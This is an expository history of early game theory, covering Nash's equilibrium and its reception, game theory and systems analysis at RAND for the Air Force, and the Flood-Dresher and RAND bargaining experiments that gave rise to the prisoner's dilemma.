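Kuhn told the 1994 seminar that von Neumann and Morgenstern criticized Nash's theory in public several times, but he did not report what they said. In the preface to the 1953 edition of their book, they gave it only what Myerson calls a "short perfunctory reference". Their reasons have to be inferred from the book, which predates Nash's work. Eric van Damme, who also spoke at the seminar, pointed out that the book already contains the equilibrium argument for two-person zero-sum games. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought the argument inadequate for other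 games, because players can gain by combining and by paying one another outside the rules. They saw "no escape from the necessity of considering agreements concluded outside the game". The duopoly supports their view, since each firm would earn 200 more under an agreement and businessmen in that position do talk to each other.

The book contains a second reason, though neither man is on record as using it against Nash. Minimax play guarantees a player a minimum average payoff whatever the others do, such as Moriarty's 40. Nash's equilibrium offers no such guarantee. A firm that makes 40 units earns 1,600 only if its rival also makes 40. If the rival makes 80, the price falls to zero and both earn nothing. Giocoli (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, explains that minimax play frees a player from having to foresee the rival's move, while an equilibrium strategy is right only if the player foresees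 it correctly.

Myerson answers the first reason by arguing that von Neumann contradicted himself. If players can choose complete plans separately, as von Neumann had argued in 1928, they can also choose their plans for forming coalitions separately, and agreements "outside the game" are moves missing from the game's description. This is a strong point about method, but it doesn't make the moves easy to specify, and for more than two bargainers Nash had values only for "some special" games.

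### Two readings of an equilibrium, and the pages Nash left out

Nash submitted his thesis in May 1950. Its section "Motivation and Interpretation" gives two reasons why people should play an equilibrium.

One of Nash's interpretations of equilibrium assumes rational players who play once and know the whole game. He wrote that a rational prediction should be unique, that the players should be able to work it out, and that knowing it should not make any of them want to depart from it. He called this "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation". Only an equilibrium meets the last condition, which rules out any other prediction, but a game may have more than one equilibrium. The 1951 article contains a game with two good candidates. Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column, and player 1's payoff is listed first.

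| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| b | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

Both (a, α) and (b, β) are equilibria. If player 1 plays b, hoping for the second, and player 2 plays α, hoping for the first, player 1 loses 4 and player 2 loses 1. Nash classed such games as "unsolvable". He added that "empirical tests" favoured (a, α), but did not describe them.

His other answer, the *mass-action* interpretation, needs neither rational players nor knowledge of the game. Imagine large populations of pursuers and fugitives, from which one of each is repeatedly drawn at random for a train chase. Everyone learns from experience the average payoff from each station, and nobody keeps choosing the one with the lower payoff. If the proportions going to each station are stable, both stations can stay in use only if their payoffs are equal, which requires three-fifths of the pursuers and two-fifths of the fugitives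 to go to Dover. The "mixed strategy" now describes the population, so no individual has to randomize. This also removes the awkwardness of applying long-run averages to a man who takes the train once. Nash thought that some groups in economics and international politics were playing noncooperative games without knowing it, though he expected only an approximate equilibrium in practice.

The section is missing from the 1951 article. When Kuhn asked in 1994 why it was left out, Nash said he could not remember. Kuhn suspected that an editor or referee at the *Annals of Mathematics*, where the article appeared, was responsible, and called the omission "a great shame". The pages were not published until 1996, in Nash's collected papers on games. Biologists had independently arrived at the population idea in 1973.

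### Did the missing pages delay the theory?

Giocoli thinks that leaving the mass-action pages out of the published article mattered. In the 1930s Friedrich Hayek, John Hicks and others had defined economic equilibrium as a state in which everyone's plans are compatible. Economists then wanted to know how people revise their plans until they reach such a state. Nash offered an answer in the mass-action pages, where players learn from experience. The published article contained only a definition and a fixed-point theorem, which didn't address the question that, in Giocoli's view, economists cared about most.

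Giocoli reports that Kenneth Binmore, a game theorist who introduced the 1996 collection, took the opposite view. Binmore thought the mass-action story would have hurt Nash's idea because it resembles the story economists told about Cournot's duopoly. In that story, firm 1 starts as a monopolist and produces 60 units. Firm 2 responds with 30, firm 1 cuts back to 45, firm 2 goes up to 37.5, and the two approach 40 each. William Fellner and others objected that each firm keeps expecting its rival's output to stay the same, even though it changes every round. Binmore argued that because Nash left out the process, economists could discuss an equilibrium without first having to explain how people reach it.

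Giocoli's best evidence is the objections of the few economists who read Nash. Shubik in 1952 and Hurwicz in 1953 both objected that the theory required players to know and work out too much, and the mass-action reading requires very little. Arguments of this type also had an audience. Jörgen Weibull, an economist at the 1994 seminar, compared the mass-action reading to Milton Friedman's 1953 defence of standard theory, which held that firms behave as if they maximized profit because competition removes those that do not. Giocoli can also reply to Binmore that economists had the version without a process from 1950 and still ignored it for decades.

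But the omitted pages contain less than Giocoli's argument requires. Nash assumed that the proportions in each population are stable and proved that stable proportions form an equilibrium, but he did not prove that the proportions become stable. If too many fugitives go to Dover, pursuers will follow them there, fugitives will switch to Canterbury, pursuers will switch too, and the proportions may cycle forever. Weibull's later theorems have the same limitation, since they show only that certain kinds of learning lead to an equilibrium if they converge. An economist in 1951 would therefore not have learned from the omitted pages how a market reaches equilibrium.

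The dates are a further problem for Giocoli. Economists made Nash's equilibrium a standard tool around 1980, about fifteen years before the missing pages were in print, so they can hardly have needed those pages. By Giocoli's own account, Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* included an evolutionary kind of argument in 1957, and this did not win economists over. Fixed points did not put off all economists either. In 1954 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu used Nash's technique to prove that a competitive economy has an equilibrium, without explaining how the economy reaches it. Giocoli answers that they belonged to a small group of mathematical economists around the Cowles Commission, whose tastes differed from those of the wider profession. This is true, but it also means that the economists best able to use Nash's idea did not need the missing pages and still ignored his games.

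Myerson compares Nash's definition with the discovery of the double helix in biology and calls it a major turning point in the history of economic thought. He is a game theorist looking back from 1999, and his account is the kind of straight-line history that Weintraub warns about. At the 1994 seminar, even Reinhard Selten, who shared Nash's prize, said that nobody in the early 1950s would have predicted the effect on economics. Myerson explains the delay by arguing that Nash's equilibrium needed further work before economists could rely on it, because it allowed some implausible outcomes and was hard to apply when players start out knowing different things. Harsanyi, the third prizewinner, remembered another cause. Nash's sharp distinction between cooperative and noncooperative games at first encouraged theorists to treat them as two subjects, and most chose the cooperative one. Their interest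 moved to noncooperative games only between about 1970 and 1980.

These explanations are compatible, and Myerson's seems the most important. It fits the timing, since economists adopted Nash's equilibrium after the repairs, and it fits what the 1951 article contained. The article's one extended application was a three-person poker game with one-card hands, in which, for example, the first player should open on a high card with probability 0.308. The article does not mention markets. The two papers Nash published in *Econometrica*, which economists did read, were about bargaining.

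### Shubik gives Nash an ancestor

Cournot's was the obvious market to start with, and there Nash's definition gave an answer that economists had long known and criticized. *Some Notes on Cournot and the Bargaining Problem* (2017), written when Nash's work was still recent, argues that the equilibrium point includes Cournot's main contribution to the duopoly problem and is open to the same major criticism. But Hurwicz noted in 1953 that Nash's equilibrium had nothing to do with the usual reading of Cournot, as a theory of short-sighted firms adjusting to each other step by step.

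Shubik, who had at first denied that the equilibrium point was relevant to economics, made it the foundation of his 1959 book *Strategy and Market Structure* by reinterpreting Cournot. In Shubik's version the firms do not adjust, and 40 units each is a position that neither would leave. He admitted, "This does not explain how or why the individuals move to this point." *Reading Cournot, Reading Nash* (Leonard 1994) traces how later economists came to see the two men's work as a single idea, the "Cournot-Nash equilibrium". Giocoli thinks that Shubik wanted a respectable ancestor for a strange new concept and chose badly. Specialists in oligopoly, the study of markets with few sellers, still wanted to know how firms reach an equilibrium, and by the late 1950s many were looking for the answer in field studies of firms.

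Myerson objects to the double name because Cournot solved particular markets and never stated a general method. He also shows that game theory could answer Fellner. A firm that sets next year's output according to its rival's output this year is following a plan, and two firms can choose such plans independently even though their outputs then depend on each other. But firms that choose plans for many years are playing a much larger game than Cournot's, with its own equilibria, and a specialist in oligopoly who accepted the argument in 1959 would still have had to work them out.

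## Game theory at RAND and why the military lost interest

Economists in the 1940s had their own working methods and little reason to give them up for game theory. The US Air Force had new bombers, atomic weapons and plenty of money, but no general theory of how to fight an air war. RAND, which was funded mainly through Air Force contracts, did more than any other institution to develop game theory from 1946 to 1962, according to Hounshell's *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (1997).

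### Military worth

Game theory reached the Air Force through wartime work on guns. In 1937 L. B. C. Cunningham, who taught ballistics for the British Air Ministry, wrote a mathematical model of combat in which both sides fire at once. In earlier theories of gunnery, one side shot at a passive target. Warren Weaver, who then directed American research on aiming guns, admired the model, and in 1942 he had statisticians at Columbia University develop it.

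The statisticians first asked whether a fighter attacking a bomber from behind should carry eight .50-calibre guns or four 20-millimetre guns. Nobody knew how much damage a bomber could take, so they tried five assumptions. Under four of them the eight smaller guns did better, and under the fifth the four larger guns had a 20 per cent advantage. Weaver called the study inconclusive but thought it useful, because the Air Force now knew what it had to measure. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* covers this work and what followed.

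In 1944 Weaver's Applied Mathematics Panel began a large study of tactics for the new B-29 bomber. Weaver wanted to tie the flight tests and gunnery experiments together with a general "economic" theory of bombing, but the air generals were "totally (and in most cases emphatically) uninterested" in the theory. He argued for it again in a report at the end of the war. He wrote that a colonel choosing a bombsight ought to weigh its accuracy against the training it requires, the time it takes to develop, the enemy's fighters and much else, and that the colonel will compare the options somehow, "either by analysis, or magic, or blind guess".

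If one bombsight destroys more targets but another results in fewer lost crews, an analyst cannot say which is better without deciding how many targets a crew is worth. Weaver called the common scale needed for such comparisons *military worth*, a single index of the gains and losses from an operation. As Weintraub recounts, Weaver compared it to utility in economics and referred his readers to von Neumann and Morgenstern for the numerical theory. Military worth would be the payoff in a game against the enemy if it could be measured, but Weaver's panel had not found a way to measure it when the war ended.

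### RAND's money and people

General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, wanted to keep the wartime scientists at work. He and General Curtis LeMay found $10 million in unspent war funds to do so, according to Prasad and Schneider in *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*. The 1946 contract with Douglas Aircraft set up "a continuing program of scientific study and research" that would give the Air Force "independent objective analyses". In less than two years the project employed more than 200 professionals. Douglas came to fear that RAND's privileged position as an adviser would hurt the company's chances of selling aircraft to the Air Force. RAND left Douglas in May 1948 with the help of a large interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation.

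The Air Force supplied 95 per cent of RAND's outside funding at the start and 68 per cent in 1959, but its contracts left the staff unusual freedom. According to Prasad and Schneider, Air Force contracts took up 56 per cent of RAND's work in the 1950s and other sponsors' contracts 7 per cent, so RAND could choose more than a third of its research. When the Secretary of the Air Force tried to rein in RAND in 1962, its president, Franklin Collbohm, replied that the only alternative to giving RAND what it wanted was to close it, and the Air Force gave in.

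Game theory received a modest part of RAND's research budget. In the first half of 1949, missiles took 29 per cent, electronics 20 per cent, mathematics 12 per cent and economics 6 per cent. The mathematicians also worked on other subjects, such as methods of computation.

John Williams, Olaf Helmer and Edwin Paxson, all from Weaver's wartime staff, brought his programme to RAND's Evaluation of Military Worth Section. At a meeting in December 1946, the Princeton statistician Samuel Wilks advised them to stay close to hard data on weapons and their effects, but Helmer wanted methods for making decisions under uncertainty, and the group tended to agree with him. The section soon split into departments of mathematics, economics and social science. Williams, who ran mathematics, steered his staff towards games that might help with air warfare. RAND also paid von Neumann $200 a month, about an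 average salary, for the thoughts he had while shaving. Lloyd Shapley, Melvin Dresher and J. C. C. McKinsey worked on the theory at RAND, as did Nash at times.

The mathematicians wrote textbooks as well as research papers. McKinsey's *Introduction to the Theory of Games* (1952) listed military strategy among the theory's uses, along with economics and statistics. Williams explained the theory to amateurs in *The Compleat Strategyst* (1954), which was later translated into at least five languages, including Russian.

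### When to fire

RAND's mathematicians studied many versions of the duel, which can represent a fighter closing on a bomber. Suppose two opponents with one shot each move towards each other, and each must decide when to fire. Let t be the chance that a shot hits, which rises from 0 at the start to 1 when they meet. A player scores 1 if he alone survives, −1 if only his opponent survives and 0 otherwise.

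Suppose first that both players can hear a shot. The player who fires first, at t, hits with probability t. If he misses, his opponent knows that he has no bullet left, walks up to him and cannot miss. The first to fire has an average payoff of t − (1 − t), or 2t − 1. This is negative before t = 1/2 and positive after it, so neither player wants to fire first before 1/2 or let the other fire first after it. Both should fire at 1/2. If one plans to wait until 0.6, for example, the other can fire at 0.59 and average 0.18. The duel has a saddle point, and its value is 0.

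When the guns are silent, neither player can tell whether the other has fired and missed. If one player always fires at 1/2, the other can fire at 2/5. He wins with probability 2/5. He misses with probability 3/5 and is then hit half the time, so he loses with probability 3/10 and his average payoff is 1/10. An opponent can exploit any fixed firing time, so the players have to randomize when they fire.

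Say that the opponent draws his firing time y at random, with probability density f(y), from the times between some earliest moment a and 1. If a player fires at x, there are two cases:

- If the opponent fires later, the player averages x − (1 − x)y, or x − y + xy.
- If the opponent has already fired, the player averages −y + (1 − y)x, or x − y − xy.

Let m be the opponent's average firing time, and let G(x) be the integral of y·f(y) from a to x, which is the part of that average contributed by times before x. Averaging over both cases gives the player

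x − m + x(m − 2G(x)).

The two players are in the same position, so the value of the game must be 0. The opponent's mixture is safe if this expression is 0 for every x between a and 1, which requires

G(x) = (1 + m)/2 − m/(2x).

At x = 1, G has to equal the whole average m, and the formula gives 1/2, so m = 1/2. At x = a, G has to be 0, so a = 1/3. The derivative of G(x) is x·f(x), and dividing it by x gives

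f(x) = 1/(4x³), for x between 1/3 and 1.

A player who fires before 1/3 averages (3x − 1)/2, which is negative. Both players should therefore wait until the chance of a hit is one in three, and then draw a firing time at random from this density. They fire before 1/2 in five cases out of eight, because a silent shot is more useful if it comes first. But in about 16 per cent of cases they wait until after 2/3. If they never did, an opponent still alive at that point could safely wait until he was certain to hit.

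### Airfields, missiles and the air war

Other games concerned how to divide forces. Suppose a defender has one missile battery and two airfields, worth 2 and 1, and the attacker has one bomber, which will destroy the airfield it attacks unless the battery is there. If the defender guards the better airfield with probability p, the attacker gains 2(1 − p) on average by attacking it and p by attacking the other. The defender does best by making these equal, so p = 2/3. By the same method, the attacker should attack the better airfield only one time in three, because the battery is usually there. RAND had solved a general class of attack-and-defence games by December 1950.

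In an air campaign, the best use of a plane also depends on how many days of war remain. In a simple example, each plane can either support the troops today or attack enemy airfields, where it destroys 0.4 of an enemy plane on average. With three days of war left after today, attacking the airfields gives up one flight in support of the troops but prevents 3 × 0.4, or 1.2, later enemy flights, so the plane should attack. With two days left, an attack would prevent only 0.8, so the plane should support the troops. If both sides can also hold back fighters to protect their airfields, the best way to divide a force depends on how the enemy has divided its own.

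RAND's staff played such a game for a whole theatre of war, first on an analogue computer and then on an IBM 701. They ran a large sample of strategies for each side and picked out the better ones by inspection. Later they solved a simplified version mathematically, and Dresher's 1961 book *Games of Strategy* has a chapter on it. Shubik and Brewer (1972), in *Reviews of Selected Books and Articles on Gaming and Simulation*, called the book a fine study and recommended the chapter for showing the analytical power of game theory and the limits on what a solvable model can include.

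### Why confidence fell

Norman Dalkey of RAND described the rise and fall of game theory in *Games and Simulations* (1964), a talk to missile defence specialists. Minimax play had appealed to soldiers, he said, because it was safe. An enemy who played badly could only help you, and you could announce your strategy in advance without expecting to lose by it. But the enthusiasm faded "rather quickly", and military applications "died down to a trickle".

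One of Dalkey's two reasons was computational. Even quite simple games proved very hard to solve, and games in which both sides attack and defend looked "utterly hopeless". For example, if each side gives its whole air force one of three tasks every day for ten days, and neither reacts to events, each has 59,049 possible plans. A table with a cell for each pair of plans has about 3.5 billion cells. In 1964 a RAND computer took two minutes to run and reduce a table of about 25,000 cells for a very simple war game. At that rate, the larger table would take about six months. Commanders do react to events, and a strategy in von Neumann's sense has to provide for every reaction, so the number of plans is far larger.

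His other reason was that nuclear war is not zero-sum, because both sides can lose disastrously. Dalkey illustrated the problem with a table in which each side, Blue and Red, aims either at the other's weapons or at what the other values, such as its cities. An attack on weapons cannot destroy enough of them to prevent a disastrous reply. The table lists Blue's result first.

| | Red attacks weapons | Red attacks cities |
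|---|---|---|
| Blue attacks weapons | even, even | disaster, win |
| Blue attacks cities | win, disaster | disaster, disaster |

If Red attacks weapons, Blue does better by attacking cities. If Red attacks cities, Blue faces disaster either way, so it loses nothing by doing the same. Red can reason the same way, so both sides destroy each other. Dalkey complained that this gives a commander no guidance if deterrence fails. He also thought that solutions for such games usually required cooperation, which hardly suited war. Nash's equilibrium requires no cooperation, but it is little help here because every outcome is an equilibrium except the one in which both sides attack weapons. A side that faces disaster whatever it does has no reason to change its choice.

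Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economics department, had raised both difficulties nine years earlier. In *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, Hitch (1955) wrote that game theory was still in its infancy and useful only for some simple military problems. He thought minimax reasoning would be good enough if the Air Force were playing a two-person game whose payoffs always added up to the same total, zero or otherwise, "but we never are", except perhaps at the lowest operational level. Hitch also objected to the safety of minimax, which Dalkey said soldiers had liked. Unless the enemy is always wise and resourceful, a player who guards against the worst gives up chances to profit from the enemy's mistakes, as Moriarty would if he played minimax while Holmes foolishly always went to Dover.

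Hitch had a stake in game theory's decline, since his department's methods were replacing it at RAND, while Dalkey wanted to revive it. Because their interests were opposed, their agreement about what went wrong is fairly strong evidence. Elsewhere, Hitch called the theory "quite disappointing" for RAND's purposes, a remark Hounshell takes from a later book by William Poundstone.

Weaver's original problem also remained. Hitch pointed out that objectives such as destroyed targets and costs such as lost crews often have no common unit, so the analyst has no payoff to put in the table. Helmer ran into a deeper version of this problem in the late 1940s, when he wanted to treat the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe as players. He asked the young economist Kenneth Arrow in what sense a country has a utility function. Arrow thought the answer was already known and agreed to write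 it up. The work led to *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), in which he proved that no rule meeting a few reasonable conditions can always combine individual rankings into a consistent ranking for the group. His Nobel Prize citation singled out the book, but his proof did not give RAND the national utility functions Helmer wanted.

### How systems analysis took over

By the mid-1950s RAND was known for *systems analysis* instead. The analyst states an objective, lists alternative ways to reach it, estimates what each would cost and achieve, and chooses among them by a stated criterion. Wartime operations research had done this for existing equipment, for example to choose a formation for a given bomber. Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, likened operations research to tactics and systems analysis to strategy. The systems analyst advises on forces five to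 fifteen years ahead, when the planes, bases and even objectives may differ.

Systems analysis prevailed even though its early large studies failed. Paxson led the first, on how best to bomb the Soviet Union, which covered more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs. His team looked for the most damage per dollar from a single strike and recommended a huge fleet of cheap bombers of the Second World War type. Air Force officers, most of them pilots who wanted faster and better planes, hated it. The team had also ignored how little material the United States had for atomic bombs. A second broad study, on air defence, also failed, and in 1951 RAND decided to attempt no more broad studies of air defence.

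The analysts then narrowed their questions. Hitch called this *suboptimization*, finding the best answer to a manageable part of a problem. The best-known result was a 1954 study of bomber bases led by Albert Wohlstetter. His team found that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers at their overseas bases before they took off, and recommended keeping the planes spread over several locations in the United States. The Air Force eventually accepted the recommendation despite LeMay's resistance.

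Game theorists could narrow their questions too, as they did with duels, but they needed payoffs for both sides before they could solve anything. A systems analyst could give useful advice without knowing how the enemy valued the outcomes, although he might still ask, as Wohlstetter did, where a clever enemy would strike. Suppose one bomber force is best if the Air Force keeps its overseas bases and very bad if it loses them. Hitch suggested looking for a force that would be almost as good with the bases and still fairly good without them, perhaps one that could refuel in the air. If the analyst found none, he could work out what it would cost to insure against losing the bases and let the generals decide whether to pay.

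RAND increasingly used war games for problems in which the enemy's reactions mattered most. In these games, people or computers played out many pairs of strategies without solving for the best one. Hitch thought war games had faults too, since different players play differently and the results are hard to interpret. RAND still taught game theory to the Air Force, but in a one-week course on systems analysis for selected Air Force audiences, only one of the roughly twenty lectures, given by Dresher, was on game theory.

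### Dalkey's case for a second look

In 1964 Dalkey thought the pessimism had gone too far. Besides the attack-and-defence games and the air-war game, he pointed to recent solutions for the timing of missile launches and promising work on duels between missiles and anti-missile missiles. All of these were tactical problems in which one side's gain was roughly the other's loss. Dalkey admitted they were not "an overwhelming story", and he did not claim that the Air Force had changed any plan because of them.

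His better argument was that the alternative, detailed simulation, was weak. A detailed simulation can follow every bomber, but it can try only a few of an enormous number of strategies. The Air-Battle Model, a simulation of global war that two of its users described in 1960, had room for 25,000 planes and 3,500 targets. Shubik and Brewer wondered where anyone would get the data to check it, and suspected that a model so large was a sign of badly stated questions. Dalkey proposed using a simple game to search for good strategies and then testing those in more detailed models. In trial runs with 160 strategies on each side, the computer threw out every strategy that was never better than some other one, which left at most six per side.

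Dalkey also tried to fix the table of mutual destruction, which treats a country as either destroyed or not. He assumed instead that as a side approaches disaster, it will demand more and more damage to the enemy for each further loss of its own. In his example with equal forces, each side then does best to aim 37.5 per cent of its force at the enemy's weapons if the other does the same, and neither suffers critical damage. He warned that his payoffs were probably a vast oversimplification of what nations want. The reassuring result depends on those payoffs, so it is better evidence that game theory could be used to analyse nuclear war than that a nuclear war would stay limited.

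### The belief that game theory set nuclear strategy

Popular accounts give the theory a much larger role. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, an essay on the RAND physicist who wrote about surviving nuclear war, claims that game theory introduced a "paranoid bias" into how RAND modelled the enemy. American Heritage claims that the atmosphere at RAND "gradually created a doctrine concerning nuclear weapons". The second claim is easier to defend because it concerns RAND, not game theory. Wohlstetter's study changed where the Air Force kept its bombers, and RAND's early work on missiles helped the Air Force win control of the intercontinental missile programme, but neither achievement required solving a game.

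The theory may still have affected how people thought. The economist Thomas Schelling used its ideas, but little of its mathematics, to discuss threats and bargaining between nuclear powers. *The Scientific Strategists Follow the Economists to an Intellectual Dead End*, a chapter on academic influence over nuclear policy, finds most of that influence in the "mental road maps" that presidents and senior officials used in confrontations, and much less in doctrine or operational plans. Such influence is real but hard to measure, and game theory's part in it is hard to separate from that of RAND's other work.

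Hitch's methods had a more direct effect. In 1961 the new Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, made him comptroller of the Pentagon and hired several of Hitch's RAND colleagues. Their handbook was *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, in which Hitch and Roland McKean had explained how to compare the costs and benefits of weapons.

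## Experiments that tested the theory on people

Hitch and Dalkey doubted that anyone could solve the games that mattered to the Air Force. Even a solved game predicts behaviour only if people follow the solution. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, both mathematicians at RAND, tested whether people do in January 1950, two months after Nash's note reached the National Academy of Sciences. They chose a hard case for the theory, a game in which both players lose money by keeping to the equilibrium.

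### A hundred rounds for pennies

Their two subjects were Armen Alchian, an economist at UCLA, and John Williams, the head of RAND's mathematics department. They played the same game a hundred times. In every round each man picked one of two moves, which game theorists now call cooperating and defecting, and they could communicate only through these choices. The table gives the payoffs in cents, with Alchian's first.

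| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

If Williams cooperates, Alchian gets 1 by defecting and only ½ by cooperating. If Williams defects, Alchian gets 0 by defecting and loses 1 by cooperating. Alchian therefore does better by defecting whatever Williams does, and the same is true for Williams. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, although both would earn more if both cooperated.

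Alchian cooperated in 68 rounds and Williams in 78, according to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*. Roth's *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (1993) gives their earnings as 40 and 65 cents. Together, these figures are enough to calculate how often each outcome occurred.

| Outcome | Rounds | Alchian earns | Williams earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 60 | 30 | 60 |
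| Only Alchian cooperates | 8 | −8 | 16 |
| Only Williams cooperates | 18 | 18 | −18 |
| Both defect | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 65 |

If both players had always defected, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, Alchian would have earned 50 cents and Williams a dollar. Alchian earned most of what he would have made from constant cooperation, while Williams earned a much smaller share of his dollar.

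Both men wrote comments as they played. Alchian at first expected both to defect, while Williams soon saw the value of cooperating. After about ten rounds they were mostly cooperating, but Alchian still defected now and then because Williams was earning twice as much. Williams usually punished him in the next round. He wrote "The stinker" and later "He's a shady character". *fairness vs goodness*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, also quotes Williams writing "I'll teach him the hard way" and Alchian complaining "He won't share."

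Under Alchian's idea of sharing, both men would cooperate for four rounds, earning him 2 cents and Williams 4. Williams would then let him defect once without retaliating, which would leave each with 3 cents. Over a hundred rounds, this pattern would give each man 60 cents. The result is fairer than constant cooperation, but it also gives Alchian 10 cents more, so his defections do not show whether he wanted fairness or money.

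Flood and Dresher concluded that people do not generally play Nash equilibria, and that a principle of "splitting the difference" better explains what they do. Flood published this experiment and five others in the 1958 article *Some Experimental Games*, where he applied the principle to the sale of a used car. If the seller would take $400 and the buyer would pay $500, for example, they should settle on $450. Flood also saw signs that people who repeat a game start near an equilibrium and then look for a better one.

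### Nash's reply

Flood printed Nash's comments along with the results. Nash objected that the players had played "one large multimove game", not a hundred separate games. In such a game, a strategy is a plan for all hundred rounds, including responses to the other player's earlier moves.

This does not change the exact prediction. In round 100 neither player has to fear retaliation, so both should defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they should defect in round 99 as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Nash accepted that constant defection was still the only real equilibrium.

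But Nash noticed that the players would also be very close to an equilibrium if each cooperated until the other defected, and then defected for ever. Against such an opponent, a player does best by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last. This gains Alchian only half a cent on top of 50 cents, and Williams one cent on top of a dollar. Nash thought that nobody could reason back through a hundred rounds, so the players would behave as if the game had no fixed end, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness" near the finish. They did roughly that. Both cooperated from round 83 to round 98, Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

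If the game has no fixed end, cooperation can be an exact equilibrium. Let d be the probability that another round follows the present one. If both players cooperate throughout, Alchian can expect ½ ÷ (1 − d) in total. If he defects, he gets 1 now and nothing afterwards, so he should cooperate if d is at least 1/2. Williams can expect 1 ÷ (1 − d) from cooperating. If he defects, he gets 2 now and ½ in every later round, which comes to 2 + ½d ÷ (1 − d), so he should cooperate if d is at least 2/3. At that probability or higher, neither man gains by defecting.

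Nash's reply preserves the idea of equilibrium but leaves it with little predictive power. It relies on a psychological assumption, outside his theory, about how far ahead people can reason. An endless game also has many equilibria. Constant defection is still one of them, and if another round is likely enough, so is Alchian's pattern of four rounds of cooperation and one tolerated defection. Game theorists call the general result the *folk theorem*, and Shubik thinks it probably came out of the informal sessions at Princeton where students invented paradoxical games. Alchian and Williams were in effect quarrelling about which equilibrium to play, which the theory did not determine.

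Nash was surprised at how much money the players had wasted: "One would have thought them more rational." He proposed a better test, in which players would change partners every round and would not learn the others' choices until the end. Flood and Dresher thanked him for the suggestion but did not change their interpretation.

By Nash's argument, the experiment provides only one observation, because a single pair of men played one long game. That is enough to refute the claim that intelligent people always play an equilibrium, since these two were unusually well qualified, but it cannot show how often people depart from one. The stakes were also tiny. Together the two men could gain only a dollar by moving from constant defection to constant cooperation, and Williams may have cared more about teaching Alchian a lesson than about the cents it cost him.

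### Tucker's prisoners

Albert Tucker, the Princeton mathematician who supervised Nash's thesis, made the game famous. He was on leave at Stanford in the spring of 1950 and had an office in the psychology department because of a shortage of offices. According to Kuhn and colleagues, a psychologist knocked on his door, asked what he was working on, and invited him to give a seminar about it, for which Tucker made up a story.

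In the *prisoner's dilemma*, the police hold two men for the same crime and question them separately. Each will get one year in prison if both keep quiet and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. Each man does better by confessing, whatever the other does. He serves no time instead of one year if the other keeps quiet, and five years instead of ten if the other confesses. If both reason this way, they each serve five years when they could have served one.

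With these prison sentences, the two men are in the same position, so they have no reason to quarrel over shares as Alchian and Williams did. They also choose only once, so Nash's objection does not apply. The two firms in Cournot's market face the same dilemma if each can make either 30 or 40 units. Each earns 1,800 if both make 30 and 1,600 if both make 40, but if only one makes 40, it earns 2,000 and its rival earns 1,500. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common view is that the dilemma shows a conflict between individual and group rationality.

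Kuhn credited Tucker with inventing the prisoner's dilemma. INFORMS's *Brief Biography* of Tucker more carefully credits him with recasting, naming and popularizing a game that Flood and Dresher had devised. Rasmusen (2000), in *Chapter Introductions for "Readings in Games and Information"*, asks whether the discovery was the table of payoffs or the story. Flood and Dresher had already found the conflict and tested it on people, so the discovery seems to be theirs. But they did not hurry to publish it, and few people would have remembered a table of payoffs in half-cents without the story. Both men hoped that a better theory of non-zero-sum games would resolve the dilemma, but none did.

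### Coalitions for money

Nash helped run the next well-known experiment. In 1952 he and three other mathematicians, Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor and Evar Nering, had people at RAND bargain in several games for more than two players. The subjects took home money in proportion to their winnings. In some games they talked face to face with few restrictions. In others the experimenters hid the opponents' identities and allowed only a small number of bids, acceptances and counter-bids, because nobody had a theory of unlimited negotiation.

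The results gave mixed support to the theory's solution concepts. Players were more cooperative than the theory suggested, apparently because they feared being left out of a coalition, and talkative players were better at getting into one. Players in identical positions often divided the money equally.

Suppose three people with a dollar to divide take a third each, although any two of them could have taken half each. On its own, this result cannot count against von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, because every possible division belongs to one of their stable sets. It is still hard to interpret, since two players have passed up a certain gain, which looks like a failure of the theory.

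Roth identifies two lessons that later economists took from the experimenters' conclusions. The first was not to keep the same players together, since people treat a series of games as one longer game. This was Nash's complaint about Flood and Dresher's design. The second was to put players in unequal positions, so that no division would be obviously fair. Roth takes the second lesson as a sign that the experimenters had lost some control over what their subjects wanted. A player who gives up money to be fair values the outcomes differently from the experimenter's payoff table, and so is playing a different game.

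As students at Princeton, Nash, Shapley, Shubik and two friends invented a game called "So long, sucker". To win, a player has to join a coalition and then double-cross his partner. Nash once did this to John McCarthy, who was so angry that he used his few remaining moves to hurt Nash. Nash told him that an easy calculation would have shown that the double-cross was in Nash's interest. McCarthy could no longer win, so he lost nothing by taking revenge, and Nash's theory did not rule it out. But if Nash had expected the revenge, his calculation might have had a different result.

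Nasar, a biographer writing decades later, says that the bargaining experiment weakened what confidence its designers still had in game theory. She says Milnor was "particularly disillusioned" and lost interest in mathematical models of social behaviour, although he remained a consultant at RAND for another ten years. Milnor's own essay on Nash, written after the 1994 prize and quoted at length in *Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* (2015), is milder. He wrote that players seldom know all the rules and one another's aims, and that no simple mathematical theory can be complete because "the psychology of the players" may be crucial.

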